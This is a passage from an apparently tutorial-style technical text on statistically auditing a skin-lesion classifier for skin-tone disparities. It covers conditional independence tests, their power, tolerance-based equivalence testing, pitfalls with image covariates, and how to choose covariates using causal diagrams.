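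The test therefore fails to reject in 84% of audits of a model with this gap and in 95% of audits of a model with none, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the model has no gap. An auditor who considered both models equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of a gap from 50% to 47%. If the negative result came from 8,700 photographs, the auditor could instead lower it to 17%.

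Patients with darker skin are scarce, making up only about 870 of a random sample of 8,700. If the auditor recruits equal numbers from both groups, the total falls to about 3,100, but 1,570 of those patients must have darker skin. However many lighter-skinned patients the auditor adds, the test still requires at least about 785 darker-skinned ones.

The auditor should choose the gap for this calculation before looking at the results. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap, as some analysts do, only restates the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power.

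A general kernel test usually needs more photographs than a correlation test because it tests for many patterns at once. Suppose the auditor divides patients into ten equally large groups by lesion diameter, keeps linear kernels on the score and the attribute, and uses a conditioning kernel that compares patients only within a group. The statistic adds up ten squared sums instead of squaring one total. Chance alone produces larger values, so the threshold rises. To detect the uniform gap of 0.02 with 80% power, the auditor needs about 18,000 photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the power is 8%.

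The kernel test keeps the same power if the model favours darker skin in five of the ten groups and lighter skin in the other five. The correlation test would reject that model only about 5% of the time at any sample size. Using Gaussian kernels on the scores makes the kernel test search for even more patterns, which reduces its power, and a long list of covariates reduces it further.

### What the conditioning kernel makes visible

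In a simulation by He and colleagues, the dependence between two variables changes direction with a third, Z. Z is standard normal, the other two variables are cos(Z) and exp(Z), each plus noise, and the correlation between the two noise terms is sin(βZ). The equivalent in a lesion audit would be a model that favours darker skin at some diameters and lighter skin at others, where β sets how quickly the two alternate. At β = 3, the direction changes about once per standard deviation of diameter. The correlation averages exactly zero over all patients.

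With linear kernels on the two variables and a Gaussian conditioning kernel of lengthscale ℓ, they derive

KCI = ½ τ⁴ e^(−β²) · √(ℓ² / (ℓ² + 2)) · (e^(2β² / (ℓ² + 2)) − 1),

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. If ℓ is very large, the last bracket approaches zero, because the kernel mixes patients for whom the dependence has opposite signs. If ℓ is very small, the square root approaches zero, because the kernel compares almost no patients with each other.

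The table uses this formula for β = 3 and 200 test cases, with exact embeddings. It divides the expected statistic by the standard deviation it would have under conditional independence. A ratio of around 2 is enough to reject conditional independence.

| Lengthscale ℓ | Expected statistic, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 26 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (constant kernel) | 0 |

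The Generalised Covariance Measure, which corresponds to the last row, raised few false alarms in the simulation but failed to detect the dependence. The standard KCI test also missed it often, because it reused a kernel chosen for one of the regressions, as was usual. The curves cos(Z) and exp(Z) change gradually, so a long lengthscale suits the regressions, but detecting the dependence requires a short one. An auditor who runs standard software and gets a large p-value may have used a kernel whose lengthscale was too long.

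He and colleagues recommend choosing the conditioning kernel separately. When there is dependence, the power of the test is approximately

Φ( √n · KCI / σ − √n · t / σ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, σ measures the sampling variation of the statistic and t is the rejection threshold. The threshold shrinks like 1/n, so in large samples the first term dominates. The best kernel is therefore roughly the one with the largest ratio of KCI to σ. The auditor finds it by maximising an estimate of this ratio on training photographs, and then runs the test on others. In the simulation, this tuned version detected most of the dependence that the standard version had missed.

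The weighted Generalised Covariance Measure can do something similar. One version uses Z to predict the sign of the product of a patient's two residuals, then weights the product by that predicted sign.

In a test of plain independence, the auditor can set the threshold by shuffling the attribute, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5% for any kernel chosen on separate data. The KCI test has no such safeguard. When the regressions are poor, a tuned kernel can pick up their errors and cause false alarms, as in the earlier runs with only 200 training cases.

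He et al. compare their procedure with a similar one by Wang et al., which tunes the kernels on all three variables and sets its threshold with the gamma approximation. Wang et al.'s procedure raised fewer false alarms but missed substantially more real dependence. He et al. attribute both differences to the gamma approximation, which makes the test less likely to report dependence. A negative result from such a test is therefore weaker evidence of independence.

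### Planting disparities to measure power

An auditor can measure the power of a complete audit by planting known disparities in the audit's own data. No simple formula gives that power for an audit with tuned kernels, estimated embeddings and an uneven mix of skin tones.

The auditor first constructs scores that are conditionally independent of skin tone given Z by predicting each score from Z, shuffling the residuals among patients with similar covariates, and adding them back to the predictions. The auditor then adds a disparity, for example by subtracting 0.02 from the score of every darker-skinned patient, and runs the whole procedure, including the regressions, the choice of kernel and the calculation of the p-value. The share of rejections over 500 repetitions estimates the power. If the true power is 80%, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

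A uniform gap is the easiest kind to find, so the auditor should plant other kinds too. One could reverse direction at the median lesion diameter, another could affect only the largest tenth of lesions, and a third could change the spread of the scores without changing their average. A test with 80% power against the uniform gap may have almost no power against the gap that reverses.

The auditor should also run the simulation with no disparity. If the test still rejects 20% of the time, part of its apparent power comes from regression errors. A rejection rate near the significance level is only partly reassuring, because the artificial scores are built from smooth predictions, which the regressions can reproduce more easily than the real relationship between score and diameter.

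In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) tested CONDOR, their method for auditing rankings, on rankings with planted bias. They predicted an outcome once from the legitimate features and once from the protected attributes, mixed the two predictions in chosen proportions, added noise, and ranked people by the result. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, none of the methods they compared detected any influence of the protected attributes when the prediction from those attributes made up less than half of the mix.

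These verdicts, which they describe as correct, are better read as misses, because the protected attributes entered the ranking directly whenever their share was above zero. A mixing share does not measure the size of a disparity, so it is unclear how serious the misses are. If race and sex predict the outcome poorly, the second prediction hardly varies between people, and even a share of 40% changes few positions. An auditor should plant disparities measured in units with a practical meaning, such as points of urgency score or percentage points of patients flagged.

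As a control, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise. CONDOR found no dependence, but the KCI implementation they used wrongly rejected conditional independence. The control is easy and worth running, but passing it proves little. Random noise has no relationship with Z for a regression to miss, so the control can't reveal the false alarms that arise when both regressions are wrong about the same covariate.

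### Why a KCI value does not measure harm

An auditor might hope to use the KCI value itself as a measure of how biased the model is. In the example with the gap of 0.02, linear kernels and a constant conditioning kernel give

KCI = (0.02 × 0.09)² = 0.0000032,

where 0.09 is the variance of the attribute. With equal numbers in both groups the variance would be 0.25, and the same gap would give a value nearly eight times as large. Doubling the gap quadruples the value. Recording scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000. A gap of 0.2 that affected only a tenth of patients would give the same value as a gap of 0.02 for everyone, although the first would be much worse for the people concerned.

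With Gaussian kernels, the KCI value also depends on the lengthscales. In the simulation with the sign-changing dependence, increasing ℓ from 0.3 to 3 reduces KCI by a factor of about 300 on the same data. A smaller KCI value for one model than for another therefore suggests less bias only if the kernels, the units and the mix of patients are also the same.

CONDOR's Protected Attribution Score does not depend on units. The method first removes what the legitimate features explain. It then converts the remaining similarities between people's ranks, and between their protected attributes, into two sets of distances. The score is a normalised correlation between these sets and lies between 0 and 1. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the score is zero in the full population if conditional independence holds. They warn that scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, because the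 score depends heavily on a dataset's scale and variance.

A score of zero does not prove conditional independence, because the final comparison includes no kernel on the legitimate features. With linear kernels, the eight images in the earlier example would score zero.

A real harm can also produce a low score. With linear kernels, the same calculation on the urgency scores would give the squared correlation. The gap of 0.02 would then score 0.0009, or 0.03 with the square root that Ferrara and colleagues use in their theorems, even though it means that darker-skinned patients lose about one in seven of the rapid appointments they would have had.

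Differences in the units of the decision are easier to interpret. The auditor can estimate the gap in average score, or in the share of patients above the cut-off, at given values of Z, and report a confidence interval. If the 1,000 photographs showed no gap, the 95% interval would still run from −0.041 to 0.041. If 16% of lighter-skinned patients are above the cut-off, the share of darker-skinned patients could be anywhere from 11% to 21%, a range that is more useful to a health service than a p-value of 1.

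Such a gap captures only one kind of dependence. An auditor can use the kernel test to look for dependence of any form, and use gaps within groups of similar patients to judge how much any dependence matters.

### Reversing the burden of proof

If the health service wants to show that its model is acceptable, the auditor can make unacceptable disparity the null hypothesis. The auditor fixes a tolerance δ in advance and tests

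H₀: |gap| ≥ δ against H₁: |gap| < δ.

An auditor who rejects this null hypothesis can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail. This is an equivalence test. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers must show that a generic medicine behaves like the original. At the 5% level, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ.

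Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply this method to the average price difference between groups after accounting for legitimate risk factors. In their audit, a model passes if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. They take their tolerances from existing guidance, such as the 5% price gap in a draft Colorado regulation.

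With a tolerance of 0.02 for the lesion model, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Photographs | Ordinary test detects a gap of 0.02 | Tolerance test passes a model with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 99% | 99% |

With 1,000 photographs, the interval is wider than the tolerance band, so no model can pass. A model can pass only if the audit uses more than about 3,000. A developer benefits from a small audit under the ordinary test, because it is unlikely to detect dependence. The tolerance test instead gives the developer of a fair model a reason to supply more data.

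Huang and Hooker also give a formula for the required sample size, but it accounts for only one end of the tolerance band. For a model with no gap, the formula gives about 6,900 photographs for 80% power, but the actual power with that many would be 60%. Accounting for both ends raises the requirement to about 9,500. If the true gap is 0.01, which is acceptable but closer to the limit, the requirement is about 27,500.

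Huang and Hooker audited 34 car insurers in Illinois using the ProPublica data described earlier. All 34 failed, with estimated surcharges of $34 to $158 a year in minority postcodes. An insurer's algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, so whatever the regression fails to explain is approximation error rather than random noise. The audit's results depend on the standard errors, and the usual ones were wrong by a factor of up to 2.6, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. An image classifier is normally deterministic too, and Huang and Hooker's remedy, a standard error that allows the size of the residuals to vary with the covariates, can be used for it too.

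Passing the pricing audit does not establish conditional independence. The paper acknowledges that strict conditional parity concerns the entire distribution of prices, while the audit tests the average difference in a linear regression. If the relationship between risk and price is curved, the estimated difference can also include some of the effect of risk.

Other tests in the fairness literature include a tolerance but still assume compliance unless the data show a violation. The null hypothesis in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) is that a group's disparity is at most the tolerance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has a two-sided version with the same null hypothesis. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies a violation, but failing to reject it certifies nothing, so a developer cannot use these tests to demonstrate compliance. They suit a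 regulator who wants to penalise only disparities that are clearly too large.

Tang and colleagues also propose more sensitive tests for early warnings. With their settings, the most sensitive one rejects in about 12.6% of cases when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance. Part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which causes rejections unrelated to any disparity in 5% of cases. An ordinary one-sided test with a level of 12.6% would detect violations more often and raise fewer false alarms when the disparity is well inside the tolerance.

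In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) queried a model one case at a time until the evidence favoured acceptance or rejection, up to a limit of 4,000 queries. They tested demographic parity and equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, with a tolerance of 0.05. On census income data, they rejected two models with parity gaps of about 0.17 in every run, after roughly 200 queries. The same models had gaps in true positive rate of 0.075 and 0.082, both above the tolerance, but 80% and 70% of the runs, respectively, ended without a verdict.

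No run accepted a model that exceeded the tolerance, but each figure comes from only 20 runs. The thresholds have no exact error guarantee. They are based on nominal risks of 20% for accepting a violation and 5% for rejecting an acceptable model, but an auditor whose priority is to avoid certifying a biased model would want the first risk to be the smaller one.

If the output and the attribute each have a few categories, an auditor can test for approximate independence in the table of counts, separately at each value of a discrete Z. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (2026) provides several such tests, in which rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that the variables are nearly independent. The choice among these tests matters because some simulated rejection rates were as high as 13% at a nominal level of 5%.

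None of these tolerance tests uses a kernel measure, but the theory of the KCI test suggests how to build one. He and colleagues prove that, when there is dependence, the estimate of KCI is approximately normal around its target in large samples. An auditor could calculate the upper confidence limit

estimate + 1.645 · σ / √n

and pass the model if this limit is below a chosen tolerance. To choose the tolerance, the auditor could plant the largest acceptable disparity and calculate the KCI value it produces, although disparities of different shapes would give different values.

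This procedure would have serious weaknesses. The normal approximation breaks down as KCI approaches zero, which is where acceptable models should be. Regression errors can also hide dependence. With linear kernels, the covariance the test measures at each value of Z is the true covariance plus the product of the two regression errors. If the true covariance is positive and the product is negative, they partly cancel, and a biased model could pass.

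The conditioning kernel would also limit the certificate. In the simulation with sin(βZ), raising β from 3 to 10 makes the bias change direction faster with Z but leaves the typical strength of the dependence unchanged. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the same change makes KCI about 50 times smaller. A tolerance that rules out the slower pattern could therefore allow the faster one, so the auditor would have to state how quickly a disparity may change with Z and still be covered by the certificate.

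## What high-dimensional images do to the test

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. That size greatly affects the KCI test if the image, or a vector computed from it, is in the conditioning set, but has no effect if the image enters only through the model's output.

### When only the output enters

In the lesion audit, the test receives one score, one skin tone and three covariates per patient. The model has already reduced each photograph to that score, so the test is no harder for a 12-megapixel photograph than for a thumbnail.

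The auditor may be able to choose which output to test. Yes-or-no decisions carry the least information, so detecting the earlier gap of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 22,000 photographs from the urgent flags alone, compared with 8,700 when the auditor has the scores. But a dependence in the scores may lie entirely below the cut-off and so not affect anyone's appointment.

A test on a vector of class scores can miss a dependence in a rare class. Suppose a model returns probabilities for five diagnoses. The melanoma probability is usually below 0.05, while those of two common benign diagnoses range from 0 to 1. The distance between two patients' vectors then depends almost entirely on the benign probabilities. If the melanoma probability fell from 0.04 on lighter skin to 0.02 on darker skin, the values of a Gaussian kernel on the whole vector would barely change. Rescaling each score to unit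 variance helps, as does testing the melanoma score separately. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 cause a similar problem. Most kernels treat 0.999 and 0.9999 as almost equal, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2, so an auditor who cares about such differences should test the log-odds.

An auditor with access to the model's internals could also test its image representation, the vector of perhaps several hundred numbers from which the last layer computes the score. If the representation is independent of A given Z, so is the score, because the score is a function of the representation. But the score can be independent of A given Z even when the representation is not. If one entry of the representation measures skin tone and the last layer gives it zero weight, a test of the representation will reject independence, even though the score doesn't depend on that entry. The rejection is a warning about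 what the model could do after retraining, but it doesn't show that the current scores depend on A given Z.

### Deep nonparametric tests

*Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* presents tests of whether an image is associated with another variable given some covariates. A neural network or other program first converts each image into a vector representation, and the method then applies an existing conditional independence test to these vectors. The paper works out when a test on such representations is valid.

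In the lesion audit, the main condition is that the network's fitted parameters are independent of the skin tones in the test sample, given the photographs and covariates in that sample. If so, and if the photographs are conditionally independent of skin tone, the representations are too. A network trained on other people's data meets the condition, as does one trained on the test photographs without labels, with or without the covariates. A network trained to predict the test patients' skin tones does not, because it could memorise them and create an association that the photographs do not contain. The second step also needs a valid test, which for continuous covariates requires assumptions of the kind that Shah and Peters showed to be unavoidable.

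This condition matters even when the auditor tests only scores. If the audited model was trained on the same photographs, its parameters reflect those patients' diagnoses, some of which it may have memorised. The diagnoses may carry information about skin tone that the photographs and covariates do not. The audit should therefore use photographs outside the model's training data.

The condition prevents false alarms but does not preserve power, since a representation can discard the feature that matters. The researchers measured this loss with brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each scan has 256 × 256 × 256 points, or about 17 million. They kept the real scans and covariates and generated an artificial third variable. In half of the designs, this variable depended on 139 features that the program FastSurfer extracts from a scan. They ran the tests with several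 representations, at sample sizes from 145 to 10,000, with 200 repetitions each.

The choice of representation greatly affected power but hardly affected false alarms. Features from FreeSurfer, a similar program, preserved most of the signal, and a 256-number vector from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, preserved less. A test based on nearest neighbours performed about as well as the best tests when it used FreeSurfer features, but with the autoencoder's vector it rejected the null hypothesis little more often than its significance level. That test also took about 37 minutes per run with 1,100 cases, so the researchers did not use it on larger samples.

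RCoT, the fast kernel test with random features, raised too many false alarms with up to 1,100 cases and performed best above that size. The Wald test, which adjusts for covariates with a linear model, instead raised too many in samples above about 1,475 when the covariates had nonlinear effects. A larger sample gave it more power to detect the effects that its linear adjustment had missed, just as a larger test set makes errors in the conditional mean embeddings easier to detect.

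The researchers then looked for real associations between brain structure and personality. An earlier study of 1,107 students had found little evidence of any. Using data from 8,634 healthy UK Biobank participants, they ran 642 separate Wald tests, one for each pairing of 107 brain measures with six traits. None was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple testing. RCoT, applied to all the brain measures jointly, detected no association either. This is good evidence against effects as strong as the simulated ones, which RCoT detected reliably at this sample size, but weaker effects remain possible.

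An auditor has to apply these methods to the audited model's own representation of the photographs. A general-purpose network's representation would be associated with skin tone simply because the photographs show skin, regardless of how the audited model uses them.

### Conditioning on the whole image

A photograph shows most of what might justify a high score, including the lesion's size, colour and border. An auditor might therefore condition on the whole photograph, to compare only patients whose lesions look the same.

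Every deterministic model passes such an audit. The score is Ŷ = f(X), so once the photograph is fixed, the score is a constant, and learning the patient's skin tone cannot add anything:

P(Ŷ | A, X) = P(Ŷ | X).

In the KCI test, the expected features of the score given X are the features of the score itself, so every score residual is zero and the covariance table C(x) is zero at every photograph. This holds for any f, so even a model that measured skin tone and gave every darker-skinned patient a score of 0 would pass. Adding age or body site to X would not change this, nor would adding random noise to the model's output, as long as the noise is independent of skin tone.

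Conditioning on anything else that determines the output has the same effect. If Z includes the representation from which the last layer computes the score, the score is constant given Z. An auditor who tests the urgent flag and includes the model's confidence among the covariates may make this mistake without noticing, because the flag is often set by comparing the confidence with a cut-off.

### Conditioning on a representation that reveals the attribute

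A vector from another network avoids this problem because it does not determine the audited model's score, but it can still determine the attribute. If skin tone is a function of Z, the attribute residuals are all zero and every model passes the test.

Real representations reveal attributes imperfectly, so the pass is a matter of degree. Let A be 1 for darker skin, let p(Z) be the probability that A = 1 given Z, and let δ(Z) be the gap in average score between the two groups at that Z. With linear kernels, the covariance that the test looks for is

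C(Z) = δ(Z) · p(Z) · (1 − p(Z)).

The test measures the gap multiplied by the variance that remains in the attribute once Z is known. If one patient in ten has darker skin and Z carries no information about which patients do, this variance is 0.09. If each patient's probability of having darker skin given Z is either 1% or 99%, it falls to 0.0099. With a standard deviation of 0.2 in the scores at each value of Z, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 8,700 photographs in the first case and 79,000 in the second. With probabilities of 0.1% or 99.9%, it takes about 790,000.

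In an audit of 3,000 photographs where the representation gives each patient a 1% or 99% probability of having a given skin tone, about 30 patients would have the skin tone that their representation makes unlikely. Nearly all the evidence would come from comparing those 30 with everyone else. They are likely to be odd cases, such as badly lit photographs, so a gap among them would be weak evidence about ordinary patients. Race and postcode in a segregated city pose the same problem, but here an auditor can't tell from the covariate's name that it contains the attribute.

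Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, examined this for skin lesions by training networks to predict attributes from 7,387 images in the public HAM10000 dataset. They then tested whether the predictions carried information about each attribute beyond what the diagnosis, malignant or benign, gave. They did for skin type, rulers, ink markings and image source. Source was the most worrying of these because it was easier to detect and more informative about the diagnosis.

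They conditioned on the diagnosis because a network can predict an attribute accurately even when the attribute isn't visible in the image. In one experiment, they invented an attribute that left no trace in the images but was correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted it well above chance by detecting malignant lesions. The apparent signal vanished when they conditioned on the diagnosis. But even if Z predicts skin tone only because it predicts disease, conditioning on Z still leaves less variance in skin tone for the test to work with.

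Medical scans reveal attributes that a person would not expect to find there. Pavlak and colleagues cite Gichoya and colleagues (2022), who predicted patients' racial identity from medical images with high accuracy. Pavlak and colleagues also cite evidence that networks trained on chest X-rays may encode race in their representations.

Linear adjustment can fail to remove the attribute from a representation. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* checks the usual remedy, which is to regress the brain features linearly on a covariate and keep the residuals. The adjusted features were still associated with sex, given all the other covariates (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶). An association with head size also remained (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶). For age, where the adjustment included a squared term, the evidence of a remaining association was weak (p = 0.067). These p-values establish that the features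 retained information about sex, but they don't measure how accurately it could be recovered.

Before conditioning on a representation Z, an auditor can estimate how much variance in A would remain. A classifier trained to predict A from Z estimates p(Z) for new photographs, and the average of p(Z)(1 − p(Z)) estimates the remaining variance. If only a tenth of the original variance remains, the audit needs roughly ten times as many photographs to detect the same gap.

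### The masked faces experiment

Both trivial passes depend on perfect regressions. With a limited number of photographs, a regression of the score on the image will not reproduce f exactly, so the score residuals still contain part of the model's behaviour. If the regression for the attribute misses something related, the product of the two errors can make the test reject. When Z is the whole image, conditional independence holds by definition, so every rejection is a false alarm.

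An experiment on photographs of faces illustrates how much the verdict can depend on the regression. *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) used 16,425 greyscale images from the UTKFace dataset, showing people aged 20 to 59. For each photograph X, the researchers made a copy Z with one region blacked out, which was the top-left corner, the nose, the mouth, the eyes or the whole face. With A as the person's age, they tested

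E[A | Z] = E[A | X, Z].

The full photograph contains everything in the masked copy, so the hypothesis is that uncovering the masked region does not improve the prediction of average age. This is weaker than conditional independence, which concerns the whole distribution of ages. He and colleagues point out that the test is in effect a KCI test with a linear kernel on age and a neural network in place of kernel ridge regression.

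The data came in ten subsets, each with its own training and test images, which gave ten p-values per region. The median p-value was above 5% for the corner, the nose and the mouth. Covering these three regions also reduced the accuracy of a separate age-prediction network the least, and the p-values fell as the loss of accuracy grew. The researchers concluded that the three regions are not important for estimating age.

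He and colleagues reran the code, then retrained the network that predicts age from the masked copy, changing nothing else. The network had originally started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and this time it started from random weights. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values dropped for every region.

The faces and ages were the same in both runs, so the drop came from the regression. The top-left corner is the clearest evidence because it shows little or nothing of the face, so a lower p-value there is unlikely to reflect real information about age. An auditor can use the same check by masking a patch of background that should be irrelevant and running the whole procedure on it. A rejection would suggest that the regressions are too poor to trust.

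Some of the pretrained network's results may still be wrong. *Test and Measure for Partial Mean Dependence Based on Machine Learning Methods* (2022) ran a similar experiment on thousands of colour photographs from another collection. Its tests also did not reject for the corner, but they rejected for both the eyes and the mouth, while most competing tests missed both. The two studies used different photographs and networks, so each could be right about its own data. But each UTKFace subset had only about 1,640 photographs for training and testing together, so the test using the pretrained network could plausibly have missed a dependence for the mouth.

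### How errors grow with the number of covariates

A masked photograph is an extreme conditioning set, but the KCI test has difficulty with far fewer covariates. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it lost power with each added covariate, even when only the first influenced the tested variables and the rest were noise. An auditor who adds an irrelevant covariate as a precaution therefore reduces the test's power.

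The brain-scan simulations used up to 15 covariates. As covariates were added, RCoT raised more false alarms in small samples. With more than two covariates, it still raised slightly too many at 1,964 and 5,000 cases. The researchers suggest this happened because RCoT used the same number of random features for Z regardless of how many covariates Z contained. Another test, which permutes the attribute according to its estimated distribution given Z, matched the best tests with one covariate but lost almost all its power as more were added.

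Pogodin and colleagues used 40 covariates and 200 test cases. One variable depended on the square of a weighted sum of the covariates. The other depended on a different weighted sum plus 0.02 times the same square, so the regressions had to fit a small squared term that both variables shared, in 40 dimensions. Neither KCI nor SplitKCI reduced the false alarm rate to 5%, but both did far better than the Generalised Covariance Measure and the corrected RBPT2.

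Part of the explanation is that, with many covariates, all pairs of patients are about equally far apart. Two patients almost always differ on some covariates, and the differences average out. The table gives the similarities for independent, normally distributed covariates and a Gaussian kernel whose lengthscale is the median distance.

| Number of covariates | Range of similarity for the middle half of pairs |
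|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.59 to 0.62 |

With 512 covariates, each patient is about equally similar to all the others. Kernel ridge regression then predicts nearly the overall average for everybody, so the effect of lesion size stays in both sets of residuals. Because the conditioning kernel is also nearly constant, the calculation reduces to HSIC, and the auditor is testing demographic parity while believing that the test accounts for 512 covariates.

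A much shorter lengthscale has the opposite effect. No two patients are then similar, so mᵢⱼ is zero whenever i ≠ j. Only the terms with i = j remain, and flipping signs in the wild bootstrap doesn't change them because qᵢ² is always 1. Every T* therefore equals T, and the p-value is 1 for any model.

The entries of a real image representation are correlated, so 512 of them behave like a smaller number of independent covariates and the effect is milder. An auditor can check how strong the effect is by looking at the similarities in K_Z. If almost all of them are close to one value, the test barely conditions on the representation.

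### Pixels and learned features

If part of the image must go into Z, the auditor has to decide what makes two images similar. A kernel on raw pixels is a poor choice because a change in lighting can increase the distance between two images more than a different lesion does. Two photographs of the same lesion, one brighter by 0.1 at all 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39 apart. Two photographs that are identical except for the lesion, which covers 2% of the image and differs by 0.5 at each value, are only 0.5 × √3,011 ≈ 27 apart.

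Skin tone affects pixel distances much as lighting does, because skin fills most of the photograph. The nearest neighbours of a patient with dark skin will mostly be other patients with dark skin, whatever their lesions look like. A pixel kernel therefore brings the attribute into Z but captures little of the medical content.

Learned features are the usual alternative. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) uses ResNet-18, a standard pretrained network, to reduce each UTKFace photograph to 512 numbers. The researchers fitted a model of the distribution of age given these numbers and tested whether it matched the true distribution. The test rejected less often as the training set grew. Its rejections were correct, since a model fitted to few photographs differs from the true distribution. The results also show that errors in a regression on 512 learned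 features can be large enough for a test to detect, and a conditional independence test could mistake such errors for dependence.

How the feature network was trained determines which images count as similar. Training on everyday photographs does little to make a network record the border of a mole, but the network may record the colour of the surrounding skin very well. Conditioning on its features could then fail to control for a legitimate influence and also absorb the protected attribute.

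### Variables measured by another model

A more transparent option is to have a separate model measure a few named quantities, such as diameter or border irregularity. This keeps the conditioning set small and lets a doctor check each measurement against the photograph. Even if the model measures a quantity accurately, that quantity may not be a legitimate covariate.

Measurement error alone can produce a rejection. Return to the example in which the expected skin tone is 0.5z and the expected score is 0.25z, with z the rescaled diameter, and in which score and tone are independent given the true diameter. Suppose a model's measurement explains 90% of the variance in diameter and its errors are normally distributed and unrelated to anything else. Among patients with the same measured diameter, the true one still varies, with variance 0.1, and it moves score and tone together. Their residual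 correlation is

(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1) / √( (0.5² × 0.1 + 0.3²) · (0.25² × 0.1 + 0.2²) ) = 0.0125 / 0.073 = 0.17.

With 1,000 photographs, a correlation test would reject almost every time. Better regressions cannot prevent this, because score and tone are dependent given the measured diameter. Rejecting is correct for the measured diameter, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the dependence persists at equal true diameters.

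Errors that vary with skin tone are worse, because they can also hide a disparity. Suppose the measuring model underestimates the diameter of lesions on dark skin by 1 mm. A classifier that responds correctly to true diameter will then appear to favour darker-skinned patients. But if the classifier makes the same 1 mm error, its scores will agree with the measured diameters, and the audit will pass a model that makes darker-skinned patients wait too long. Two networks trained on the same photographs, mostly of light-skinned patients, could easily share this error. The auditor should check the model's measurements against ruler measurements for a sample of lesions in each range of skin tone.

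Sometimes a network predicts the protected attribute. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) trained networks to extract skin type from photographs of faces, used an existing network for gender and age, and adapted several statistical tests to allow for errors in the extracted labels. Even the three human annotators rarely agreed on the two middle types of the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, so the researchers merged those types. Their tests examine the composition of a dataset, for instance whether men and women have the same mix of skin types, and the correction for label errors would need further work before an auditor could use it with KCI.

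Purely random errors in the attribute labels reduce power without causing false alarms. Suppose one patient in ten has darker skin and a network labels each group correctly 90% of the time. Half of the patients it labels as darker-skinned are actually lighter-skinned. A true gap of 0.02 in average score shrinks to just under 0.01 between the labelled groups, and the audit needs about 22,000 photographs instead of 8,700 to detect it.

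Errors in the skin-tone label are rarely random when the label and the classifier's score come from the same photograph. In a dim photograph, a network may label the skin as darker than it is, and the classifier may give the lesion a lower score because its border is hard to see. The audit would then find an association with measured skin tone even if the scores were independent of true skin tone given Z. Measuring the skin with a colorimeter, or at least from a second photograph in different light, removes this source of error.

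## Choosing the legitimate covariates

Even with accurate measurements and good regressions, the same model can pass with one set of covariates and fail with another. Causal diagrams help an auditor see the consequences of each choice. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. A variable V can link skin tone A to the score Ŷ in three basic ways.

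| Role of V | Diagram | Ŷ and A without V in Z | Ŷ and A with V in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A ← V → Ŷ | Dependent | Independent |
| Mediator | A → V → Ŷ | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider | A → V ← Ŷ | Independent | Dependent |

The table assumes that nothing else links A and Ŷ. Body site can be a common cause if the auditor measures skin tone beside the lesion, because forearms are usually more tanned than backs and the model may score lesions on the two sites differently. Few people would object to including body site in Z. Mediators are harder to judge because an arrow out of A often represents both biology and the way institutions treat people with a given skin tone.

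### A missing covariate

Suppose the model scores lesions by size alone, giving large ones 0.8 and small ones 0.4. Darker-skinned patients tend to reach the service later, when their lesions have grown. Among patients with cancer, 70% of those with darker skin have large lesions, compared with 40% of those with lighter skin. The diagram is

A → size → Ŷ, with Y → size.

An auditor who conditions only on the diagnosis Y finds average scores of 0.68 and 0.56 for cancer patients in the two groups and, with enough photographs, rejects conditional independence. If Z also includes lesion size, the model passes, because it gives equally large lesions the same score. Conditioning on size would still detect a model that also responded to skin tone, whereas conditioning on the whole image lets every model pass.

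*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) calls this pattern a presentation disparity, in which the same disease looks more severe in a group that doctors diagnose later. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of inconsistent referral policies, under which patients in different places are sent for ultrasound at different stages of disease. The disease may then be easier to predict in some groups than in others. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) concludes that, in such cases, performance gaps between groups are unlikely to be meaningful measures of algorithmic bias on their own. The same caution applies to a test of equalized odds.

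The rejection in the example is statistically correct, because scores do depend on skin tone given the diagnosis. But concluding that the model treats lesions of the same size differently by skin tone would be an error, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

### A covariate that carries the disparity

Now suppose that 90% of photographs of light skin are sharp, but only 50% of photographs of dark skin. The model gives sharp photographs 0.8 and blurred ones 0.4, whatever the skin tone, so the diagram is

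A → sharpness → Ŷ.

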